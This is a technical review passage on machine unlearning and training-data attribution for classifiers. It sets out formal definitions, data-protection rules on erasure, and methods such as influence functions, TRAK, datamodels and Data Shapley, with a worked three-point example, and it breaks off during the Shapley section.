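# Choosing and removing training data from a classifier: attribution scores, unlearning, and comparison with retraining from scratch

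## What it means to remove training data from a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or tissue scans into those that show a tumour and those that don't. Developers usually build one by collecting examples, labelling each with the right answer, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. A developer may later want to remove certain examples because a patient withdraws consent, or because an engineer discovers that someone planted false ones. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change the trained classifier so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples.

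### Why deleting the file is not enough

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes millions of them. Given the pixel values of a photograph, the formula produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A standard rescaling then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The weights are random before training, so the network's answers are random too.

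The loss on an example measures the network's error. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for thousands of batches, passing over the whole dataset many times.

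After that, the classifier no longer uses the files. It needs only its weights to classify a new photograph. Deleting a training photograph from the disk therefore doesn't change the classifier, because the weights keep whatever that photograph contributed. The developer also can't look up the photograph's share and subtract it, because each training step started from the weights that earlier steps had left behind. A photograph in the tenth batch therefore also affected the gradients of every later batch. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, likewise says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that each piece of data makes a diffuse contribution to a neural network, and that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

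For a few kinds of classifier, deleting a training example is enough to remove its influence. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the most similar ones, so a deleted example no longer affects its predictions. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) counts such methods among the easy cases.

Work on removal also relies on the margin and the Hessian. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others on one input. A common version is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is zero at even odds, and it separates probabilities that look alike, such as 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to margins of 4.6 and 6.9. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, that is, how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes.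 Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, write it as a K-by-K table for a model with K weights, so a network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries. Despite its size, the Hessian is useful. The gradient on a training point gives the direction in which that point pushed the weights, and the Hessian helps to estimate how far they would move back without it. Influence functions combine the gradient and the Hessian to predict the effect of a removal without retraining.

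### What counts as removal

The forget set is the training points whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The developer trains the retrained model from scratch on the retain set alone. This model is the usual standard for a removal because the forget set played no part in its training. Some papers call it the oracle.

This standard is less demanding than the word "forget" suggests. A retrained classifier may well label a deleted photograph of a cat correctly, because it learned what cats look like from thousands of other photographs. Removing the photograph means removing only what it added to the rest of the training data, so a method that forces the classifier to mislabel it goes too far. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) write in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the loss on a forgotten point should rise only as far as its value under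 the retrained model.

Comparing an unlearned model with the retrained one is harder than it sounds, because there is no single retrained model. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two runs on identical data produce networks that differ in nearly every weight and disagree on some inputs. An engineer who set an unlearned network beside one retrained network would find differences even if the unlearning were perfect. What the dataset and the training procedure do fix is a distribution: the range of models that could come out, and how probable each of them is. (If the loss has a single lowest point and training always reaches it, the distribution shrinks to one model and the difficulty disappears. Neural networks are not like that.)

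Ginart and colleagues define exact deletion in terms of distributions over models. Their deletion operation takes a dataset *D*, a model trained on it by an algorithm *A*, and the index of the point to delete. The operation is exact if, for every dataset and every point, the models it returns have the same distribution as the models *A* produces from *D* without that point. Georgiev and colleagues state the condition for whole forget sets and call it exact unlearning. When the distributions are equal, the unlearned model is exactly as likely as the retrained one to have any given property. Because the definition is a condition on the procedure, nobody can certify exact unlearning by inspecting one set of weights.

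Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so every training algorithm has at least one exact deletion operation, and the only difficulty is computing time. The definition does not protect the privacy of people in the retain set. Ginart and colleagues point out that an algorithm that printed its whole dataset in the clear could still support deletion. After a deletion, the printout would omit the forget set but still expose everyone in the retain set.

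For deep networks, exact unlearning tends to cost too much computation or too much accuracy. That is why Georgiev and colleagues turn to a looser aim, (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning. Let *O* be any collection of possible models, for instance all those that give a certain patient's scan a 99% probability of showing a tumour. The condition is

Pr[unlearned model is in *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *O*] + δ,

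and the same again with the two models swapped. In words: whatever property one picks, unlearning may produce a model with that property at most slightly more often than retraining would, and at most slightly less often. The number ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ allows a small extra difference on top. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and suppose that retraining gives a model in *O* 20% of the time. Unlearning must then do so between about 17% and 23% of the time. If retraining never gives a model in *O*, unlearning may do so at most 1% of the time. With both numbers at zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning again.

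The form of the inequality comes from differential privacy, a family of guarantees that limit how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. When ε is small, someone who sees the unlearned model can infer hardly more about the forget set than someone who sees a retrained one. At ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, and the inequality rules out very little.

Researchers can prove such guarantees for simple models, mainly those with a bowl-shaped loss. For large networks, methods with proofs usually lower accuracy or require training differently from the start, such as by training separate models on separate shards of the data. Checking the condition directly is also infeasible, because it would require comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights for every forget set that might matter. Most work therefore compares the models' outputs on particular inputs,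 using measures such as KLoM or membership inference attacks.

### Where the term comes from, and why retraining costs too much

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the field its name. The paper covers computer systems more broadly than classifiers. These systems constantly derive new data from old data, and deleting the original leaves the derived data in place. For example, a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!* The owner deleted the search record but kept receiving news about the show on his phone.

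Cao and Yang avoided full retraining by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, if a simple spam filter works from counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, removing an email means subtracting its words from the counts and recomputing the result. Cao and Yang applied this method to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. On real data from Huawei, retraining Zozzle without one polluted sample took over a day, while their method took less than a second.

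This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network. Each training step sums gradients over a batch, but those gradients depend on the current weights, which the deleted point has already shifted. Subtracting that point's gradients would leave all the others slightly wrong. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues wrote that only a handful of learning algorithms supported fast deletion, and that none of them used randomness. They added k-means clustering, which groups data without labels, to that list and made deletion on average more than a hundred times faster across six datasets.

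They also calculated how much faster deletion could be than retraining. Training on *n* points takes time at least proportional to *n*, because the algorithm has to process every point once. Averaged over *m* deletion requests, the minimum is roughly *n*/*m* per request, even if the deletions themselves take almost no time. Retraining for each request takes time at least proportional to *n*, so with a thousand requests it takes at least a thousand times as long as the minimum. A developer may not care if a small image classifier trains in minutes. But large models can take weeks to train, and a developer who retrained for each request might never finish a run before the next request arrived.

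### Requests and repairs

Cao and Yang listed privacy and security among the reasons to forget data, the security case being one where an attacker has polluted the training set. Researchers still call both unlearning, although a privacy request usually identifies the data to remove, while polluted data may have to be found first.

In a deletion request, someone outside the project decides which data points to remove, so the recipient does not choose the forget set. Ginart and colleagues open with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, whose genetic and medical records from half a million people have been used to train thousands of classifiers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. Locating the records to delete can take some effort, but it does not involve the model's behaviour. For instance, when a photograph carries no name, the CNIL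 suggests that the person may supply a picture or a username.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, subject to five exceptions. Whether this right extends to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a test for this in December 2024. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set or obtain such data through queries. If a developer has trained on data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the offending part of the dataset or, if that is not possible,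 the whole dataset, the model, or both. In judging whether such an order is proportionate, the regulator may consider that the developer could retrain.

In January 2026, the CNIL said that the right to erasure applies to models that are not anonymous, and that retraining is the most effective response. A developer may batch requests and retrain periodically. The GDPR's deadline is one month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests, so a developer who batches might manage with four to twelve runs a year. Where even that would be disproportionate, the developer may refuse to retrain. In the CNIL's example, a developer may in principle reject a public figure's request for erasure from a large language model, given the cost. But if an insurer's model gives answers that expose the settlement of a customer's claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution. The fallback is to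 filter the outputs, which leaves the data in the weights and so is not unlearning in either formal sense. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

Enforcement seems to lag behind these texts. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers a year of investigations by 32 authorities, with answers from 764 organisations. None of the seven recurring problems it identifies concerns trained models; the closest are backups and poor anonymisation. This is weak evidence because the survey covered organisations of every kind, but it suggests that regulators have so far focused on databases.

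The legal test and the formal definitions also measure different things. A model could count as anonymous without any unlearning, in which case the right to erasure would apply only to the dataset. A perfectly retrained model could still leak data about the people who remain in its training set. Classifiers are less prone to this than systems that generate text, since they output only a label and some probabilities, but they can still leak data. Cao and Yang cite an attack on a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin, in which an attacker with some demographic information about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

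A developer who notices that a classifier confuses two classes, or misreads any image with a certain mark in the corner, may suspect the training data but have no list of the bad points. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, use "corrective unlearning" to mean removing the harm done by bad data when only part of that data is known. They argue that this differs from unlearning for privacy in several ways. Deleting sound data for privacy usually makes a classifier a little worse, whereas removing bad data should make it better. The bad data also needs no privacy protection. Finally, the retrained model is a safe standard only if the forget set is complete. Any bad points the developer missed are still in the retain set, so the retrained classifier learns the same fault again.

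The main difficulty in a deletion request is the amount of computation it takes, but to repair a classifier, the developer must also infer which training points to remove. Goel and colleagues note that the difficulty of this inference depends on how many bad points the developer has already identified, how many dimensions the data has and how hard the manipulation is to detect. A developer with a faulty classifier and fifty thousand training images has to find the forget set before removing anything. Attribution scores help with that search by estimating how a chosen behaviour would change if the developer removed one training point.

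## Why attribution scores are used to choose the points

A developer repairing a classifier wants to know which set of training points, once removed, would change the faulty behaviour most. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, write this down as an optimisation problem. The developer first picks a target behaviour, which can be any number that depends on the model's weights, such as the margin on a photograph that the classifier gets wrong. The group effect of a set *S* is then

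target behaviour after retraining without *S* − target behaviour now,

and the task is to find the set of at most *k* points with the largest group effect. The definition is simple, but checking a single candidate set takes a training run.

### The cost of searching by retraining

CIFAR-10, a standard test dataset in this literature, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every photograph takes 50,000 training runs, or almost six years on one machine if each run takes an hour. Small networks train much faster. In *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), training a network on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors trained about 40,000 such networks a day. Leave-one-out runs use almost twice as much data, so one run per photograph would take two or three days on that machine.

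One run per photograph doesn't reveal much, though, because the random differences between runs often hide the effect of removing a single point, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns. In an experiment with a small network and a dataset on concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that removing different points did shift the average output slightly, but the shifts only showed up over a very large number of runs. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one effect to within an error of σ takes a number of runs proportional to 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many runs. A developer who wanted an error of a tenth of the spread between runs would need about a hundred runs per photograph, or five million for CIFAR-10.

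Even exact leave-one-out effects wouldn't tell the developer which *set* to remove, because removing several points together can have an effect that removing each one alone doesn't reveal. There are also too many sets to test. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of training photographs, and the number of different sets of 500 (1% of the data) has more than 1,200 digits. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Hu and colleagues point out that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

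### Replacing the search with a sort

An attribution score avoids the retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, to estimate every point's leave-one-out effect from one trained model. The estimate uses the training point's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the target behaviour. A positive score here means removing the point would raise the target behaviour. Some papers use the opposite convention, including Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, which scores the effect of giving a point *more* weight. Under that convention, a positive score for the loss on a test input means the training point is harmful.

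To get from single points to a set, the developer assumes that the group effect of 500 points is the sum of their separate effects. The best set of 500 is then the 500 points with the highest scores, provided that those scores are all positive, because swapping any of them for a lower-scoring point can't raise the sum. So the developer only has to sort 50,000 scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that the same sorted list works for sets of any size, but that the shortcut ignores interactions between points and so over-counts near-duplicates.

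Ilyas and colleagues used this kind of search to find how few training photographs a prediction depends on. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test photographs, they looked for the smallest set whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify it on average. Their scores came from datamodels, linear functions that predict the margin on one photograph from the list of training photographs the network saw. They removed the 10 highest-scoring training photographs, then the 20 highest, then 40 and so on, retraining a few networks each time. From these runs they estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe.

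For about half of the test photographs, removing 250 or fewer training photographs (0.5% of the data) was enough to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best of the other methods Ilyas and colleagues tried needed more than 600. Retraining without the chosen photographs confirmed the result for over 90% of the test photographs. The same search with the sign reversed can be used to repair wrong predictions. The scores took a lot of computation, since fitting the datamodels required training 300,000 networks, but the same networks were used for every test photograph.

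Koh and Liang traced a wrong prediction to its cause using a single model. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 20,000 records of diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was not obvious from the weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked children. But when Koh and Liang computed scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Deleting the three children who returned would still be an odd way to fix the model, because their records are accurate and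 the errors came from the absence of the other 20 children.

### An example with three training points

A very small classifier shows how the scores work. Let *f*(*x*) = θ*x*, with a single weight θ, and let the classifier answer +1 when *f*(*x*) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The training data are A (*x* = 1, label +1), B (*x* = 2, label +1) and D (*x* = 4, label −1). D is mislabelled and should have been +1. Least-squares training picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared differences between *f*(*x*) and the labels, which gives

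θ = (1×1 + 2×1 + 4×(−1)) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = −1/21 ≈ −0.048.

So *f*(1) is −0.048, and the classifier wrongly answers −1 at *x* = 1. The target behaviour here is *f*(1). For this model, the first-order estimate of how much *f*(1) changes when a point (*x*, *y*) is removed is *x* × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) / 21. At D, *f*(4) is −0.190, which is 0.810 above the label, so the estimate is 4 × 0.810 / 21 = +0.154. With so few points, retraining to check the estimate is also easy.

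| Point removed | Estimated change in *f*(1) | True change | *f*(1) after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.050 | −0.052 | −0.100 |
| B | −0.104 | −0.129 | −0.176 |
| D | +0.154 | +0.648 | +0.600 |

The scores rank the points correctly. They also correctly predict that removing D will flip the answer at *x* = 1, since −0.048 + 0.154 is positive, but the true change is 4.2 times the estimate. Hu and colleagues explain that in least-squares regression, the true change equals the estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the point's leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on that point's position. Here *h* is *x*²/21, so it is 16/21 for D and 1/21 for A. The estimate treats the curvature of the loss as fixed, but D supplies most of that curvature, so removing D changes the weight much more than estimated.

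The error is therefore worst for extreme points, which may be the ones the developer most needs to find. Hu and colleagues prove that the error can even change the ranking, so that the highest-scoring point doesn't have the largest effect. In a big dataset, a single point rarely has as much leverage as D. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

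### The four premises

Using scores to choose a repair rests on four premises:

- The target behaviour captures the fault.
- The score estimates the effect of removing the point.
- The effects of separate removals add up.
- The method of deletion gives the model that retraining would have given.

If the target behaviour doesn't capture the fault, even a perfectly accurate ranking can fail to show which points caused it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed how much the ranking can depend on the target. They used a simple classifier of clothing photographs, for which they could compute the exact effect of one extra training step on each point, so estimation error could not explain differences between rankings. Switching the target from the loss to the correct class's logit changed the ranking substantially, as did switching to the hard margin, which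 is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Scores for the model's answers identified the examples with wrong answers fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores for the loss on its explanations were only 0.11 to 0.13. Some targets give no ranking. Hu and colleagues note that every score is zero when the target is the total training loss, because training has already brought the gradient of that loss to zero. If a developer chooses the wrong target, deleting examples may improve the target without fixing the fault.

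For neural networks, there is more serious doubt about whether the score estimates the effect of removal. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that these networks usually violate the assumptions behind influence functions: the Hessian often has no inverse, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train until the weights settle. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided this problem by differentiating through the entire training run. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. Attribution scores can therefore predict the effect of a removal, though many of those in use have done so badly.

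*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that the method with better predictions needs a separate pass back through training for every prediction under study. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the data order fixed. If the developer retrains with new random choices, part of the outcome is noise that no score can predict. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores varied between runs and warns that deletions based on one run can unexpectedly harm the next model.

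When attribution scores are wrong, the developer deletes points that have no effect or points that the classifier needs. In experiments on fine-tuning four language models, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that deleting high-scoring examples had no reliable advantage over deleting random ones. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a strong effect, so the scores contained useful information but did not reliably predict the effect of deletion.

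The assumption that effects add up fails even for the three-point classifier. Removing B alone lowers *f*(1), so B comes last in the ranking. But after D is removed, removing B raises *f*(1) from 0.6 to 1. The best pair to remove is D and B, which sorting would not find. When effects interact like this, the developer may miss a better set or delete more points than necessary.

Retraining from scratch satisfies the last premise automatically. A faster unlearning method may not, so the fault can survive even when the developer chose the right points. A crude method might also remove the fault by damaging the classifier in general, which would make a poor selection look good. One retraining run can usually show whether the problem is the selection or the unlearning method. If the retrained model still has the fault, the selection was wrong or incomplete, and if only the unlearned model has it,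 the unlearning method failed.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, tested the procedure from computing scores to retraining the model on five text-classification tasks. They used logistic regression, for which influence functions work well. Their basic method sorts the training texts by estimated effect and adds them to a set until the prediction is expected to flip. A refined version then re-estimates the effects to shrink the set. For movie reviews represented by word counts, the refined version found a set for 78% of test reviews, and retraining without that set flipped nearly all of those predictions. In one case, the model misclassified a positive review that mentioned sex and drugs, and removing a single negative training review that also mentioned them was enough to correct the prediction.

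The method did less well on other tasks. For tweets represented by the output of a neural language model, it found sets for 90% of test tweets, but removing those sets flipped the prediction for only 68% of test tweets, so about a quarter of the sets failed. For graded essays, it found a set for only about a tenth of the test essays.

### Other ways to choose the points

A developer could instead delete the points with the highest loss, the largest gradients or the closest resemblance to the misclassified input, or delete points at random. These rules often take less compute, but they don't estimate how removal would change the target behaviour, so each works only where the quantity it uses correlates with that effect.

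Choosing points by loss selects those that the model fits badly. In the three-point example, it selects B, whose prediction is off by 1.10, but removing B makes *f*(1) worse. D has the smallest error of the three because its influence on the fit moved the line towards it. A harmful point can therefore have a low loss if it influences the model enough to be fitted well, while correct but difficult examples may have a high loss.

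The size of a point's gradient measures how strongly the point pulls on the weights. Choosing the point with the largest gradient does pick D, but only because the example has a single weight, so any pull on it changes *f*(1). In a network with millions of weights, a point may pull strongly on weights that hardly affect the faulty prediction. The size also has no sign, so it does not show whether removing a point would help or harm. B ranks second by this measure, although removing B alone would be harmful.

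Choosing the nearest training point to *x* = 1 selects A, and removing A also makes matters worse. Koh and Liang show what similarity leaves out for logistic regression. Their influence formula combines a measure of similarity with a factor that shrinks towards zero when the model already fits the training point confidently, and with the inverse Hessian, which accounts for how much the rest of the data limits the change in the model. In a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the Hessian made every training 7 look helpful for a test 7, although many were harmful.

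Li and colleagues show that a similarity score matches the exact effect of a different intervention, a small step that raises the model's output on the training point. That step is the same whatever the point's label, so it is not surprising that similarity did little better than chance at finding wrong labels in their tests.

Still, similarity can work well. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) took features from one network trained without labels and used them to rank only the training photographs in the test photograph's class by similarity to it. Removing up to 1,280 of these flipped 55% of 100 CIFAR-10 predictions. Datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks flipped 31%, but datamodels fitted to 300,000 did better than similarity.

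The restriction to one class probably explains much of this success, because a similar photograph with the same label usually supports the prediction, so the rule doesn't need a sign. To repair an error, a developer could search only the class that the classifier wrongly predicts, which leaves only D in the three-point example. That would fail when the responsible points don't resemble the misclassified input. Koh and Liang found such a case in a network that told dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a fish were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

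Choosing points at random uses no information about the fault, so a random 500 of 50,000 points will contain, on average, 1% of the bad ones. Random choice is useful as a baseline, because deleting any 500 points and retraining will change the classifier a little. If deleting 500 points picked by a selection rule changes the target behaviour no more than deleting a random 500, the rule hasn't helped.

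## Computing attribution scores

The methods below estimate leave-one-out effects, or related quantities, with less computation than measuring those effects directly. Some use derivatives of a single trained network, while others train thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and fit a simple model to the results. Two methods can disagree even if both are accurate, because one may estimate the effect of removing a point from the full dataset and another the point's average effect in much smaller datasets.

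### Influence functions

Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over *n* training points, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). To estimate the effect of removing a point *z*, Koh and Liang first ask what would happen if it counted slightly more. They add a small multiple ε of its loss, so that training would minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ).

The point already contributes *L*(*z*, θ)/*n* to the average, so setting ε = −1/*n* cancels its contribution and has the same effect as removing it. The derivation goes as follows:

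1. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero.
2. If ε is small, the weights move by only a small amount Δ. The gradient of the average loss was zero at θ̂, and moving by Δ changes it to about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss. The condition in step 1 becomes *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0.
3. Solving for Δ gives −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). With ε = −1/*n*, the estimated change in the weights is (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

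Multiplying this by the gradient of the target behaviour *t* gives the attribution score:

score of *z* = (1/*n*) ∇*t*(θ̂) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the loss for the three-point classifier from the previous section is half the squared error, the Hessian is 21/3 = 7, the gradient of the loss on a point (*x*, *y*) is *x*(*f*(*x*) − *y*), and the gradient of *f*(1) is 1. The formula then gives *x*(*f*(*x*) − *y*)/21, the same estimate as before.

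The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and the weights are fully trained, but neural networks usually meet neither condition. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, that direction's contribution to the score has the wrong sign. If the loss is almost flat in a direction, *H*⁻¹ divides by a number close to zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.001 is treated as having curvature 0.011, which cuts its contribution to an eleventh, while a direction with curvature 10 hardly changes. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights, so the developer is estimating a slightly different removal.

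Many implementations also replace *H* with the Gauss–Newton matrix *G*, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits but treats the logits as linear functions of the weights. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that *G* never has negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

### Avoiding the full inverse

For a network with *p* weights and *n* training points, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations. With ten million weights, *p*³ is 10²¹. But computing the score requires only the product *H*⁻¹∇*t*, a list of *p* numbers called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Koh and Liang compute it once for each test input and take its dot product with the gradient of every training point. Scoring every CIFAR-10 training image for one test image therefore takes one such product and 50,000 gradients, roughly a single pass over the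 data.

They obtain the product from an older shortcut: software can multiply a Hessian by a list of numbers in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without ever writing the Hessian out. LiSSA, a method from optimisation research, uses repeated multiplication to do the work of division. For a number *a* between 0 and 2,

1/*a* = 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …

and the same series works for a matrix if its curvatures are in that range. The developer scales the loss to make this true, sets *r* = *v*, where *v* is the gradient of the target, and repeatedly replaces *r* with *v* + *r* − *Hr*, using a new random batch of training points to estimate *H* each time. The result settles around *H*⁻¹*v*.

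The series converges slowly in flat directions, where *a* is small. For *a* = 0.5, ten terms come within 0.1% of the answer. For *a* = 0.01, a hundred terms give 63, but the answer is 100. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats for a handwritten-digit model with only 7,840 weights. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping early also distorts the result by acting like extra damping, which suppresses the flat directions most.

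EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The gradient for the weight between input *i* and output *j* is the value of input *i* times the gradient at output *j*. If input values and output gradients vary independently, the trillion entries can be computed from two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. It is then enough to invert these two tables. EK-FAC also corrects the curvature in each direction that the tables define, by measuring the actual size of the gradients in that direction.

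The developer collects the tables in one pass over the data and reuses them for every test input. However, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and its independence assumption is only roughly true. Convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across a whole image and are standard in image classifiers, require two further assumptions. More computing time doesn't remove the errors these approximations cause, whereas it does keep improving LiSSA's estimates.

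Zhu and Cangelosi argue that for large models, EK-FAC has a significantly smaller error than LiSSA. Their proof assumes that EK-FAC identifies the directions of curvature exactly and errs only in the amount of curvature along each one. It leaves out the errors EK-FAC makes by ignoring interactions between layers, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate on a real network.

### TracIn and TRAK

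TracIn needs no Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. A training step on a point *z* with step size η moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), which lowers the loss on a test point *z*′ by about η∇*L*(*z*′) · ∇*L*(*z*). Adding this up over every step that used *z* shows how much those steps helped with *z*′. Since it is impractical to store the weights at every step, the developer saves copies at a few checkpoints and computes

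score of *z* = Σₖ ηₖ ∇*L*(θₖ, *z*′) · ∇*L*(θₖ, *z*),

where θₖ are the weights at checkpoint *k*. This takes one training run, plus a gradient for every training point at every checkpoint.

The sum describes the training run that took place. Without *z*, later steps would have started from different weights, and other training points might have had the same effect on the network. If the dataset contains two copies of a photograph, TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it, even though removing one might change very little.

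TRAK applies the influence formula to a simplified version of the network:

1. Near its final weights, approximate the network's output as a linear function of the weights. Each training example's gradient then serves as a list of features, and the network becomes a logistic regression on those features, which suits influence functions.
2. Shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to a few hundred or a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
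3. Compute the influence scores in the small regression, where the inverse is cheap.
4. Repeat with several separately trained networks and average, so that the scores depend less on the accidents of one run.

With *k* networks, *N* training points and *n* test points, the method requires computing *k*(*N* + *n*) gradients, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. Its weak point is the linear approximation in the first step, and *TRAK* (2023) says that the method's effectiveness depends on how suitable that approximation is. The developer also has to choose how many numbers to keep when shrinking each gradient. Wang and colleagues tried eight sizes between 128 and 20,480 on part of CIFAR-10 and found that 512 worked best, so keeping more numbers per gradient doesn't always help.

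### Datamodels and Data Shapley

Datamodels use no gradients of the trained network at all. Ilyas and colleagues train networks on *m* random subsets *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ of the training data and record the target behaviour *t*ᵢ of each one. They then fit a linear function that predicts the target from the list of points in the subset. Georgiev and colleagues write the regression as finding the coefficients *w* that minimise

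(1/*m*) Σᵢ (*w* · 1(*S*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|.

Here 1(*S*ᵢ) is a list with a 1 for every training point in the subset and a 0 for every other point, so *w* · 1(*S*ᵢ) adds up the coefficients of the points in the subset. The last term pushes most coefficients to zero, which assumes that a prediction depends strongly on only a few training points. Without this term, the regression would have 50,000 coefficients to fit and would partly fit the random differences between runs. A point's coefficient is its estimated contribution, and the score for removing the point is the negative of that coefficient.

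At the training speed that Ilyas and colleagues reported, their 300,000 networks would take about a week on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The networks used to fit a datamodel are trained on subsets of the dataset, never on all of it. If the subsets are random halves, a coefficient measures the average effect of including a point when about half of the others are missing. If a photograph has one near-duplicate, the duplicate is missing about half of the time, so the photograph may get a large coefficient even though removing it from the full dataset would have little effect. Georgiev and colleagues report that datamodels still predict well for training sets that were not drawn at random, which suggests that this difference is often tolerable.

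Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in a 2019 paper of that name, averages over datasets of every size. It comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among players. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) places it in a family of methods that treat training as a cooperative game. One adds the training points in a random order, retrains after each addition, and notes how much each point changes some measure of performance *v*, such as test accuracy. The point's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Equivalently, for a dataset of *n* points,

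value of *z* = (1/*n*) Σₖ average of [*v*(*S* with *z*) − *v*(*S*)] over all sets *S* of *k* other points,

with *k* running from 0 to *n* − 1. An exact calculation needs a model for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets. In practice, Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and stop partway through each one, when further points hardly change the performance.

The three-point classifier shows how this differs from plain removal. Let *v* be *f*(1), and suppose that *f*(1) is 0 before any training.

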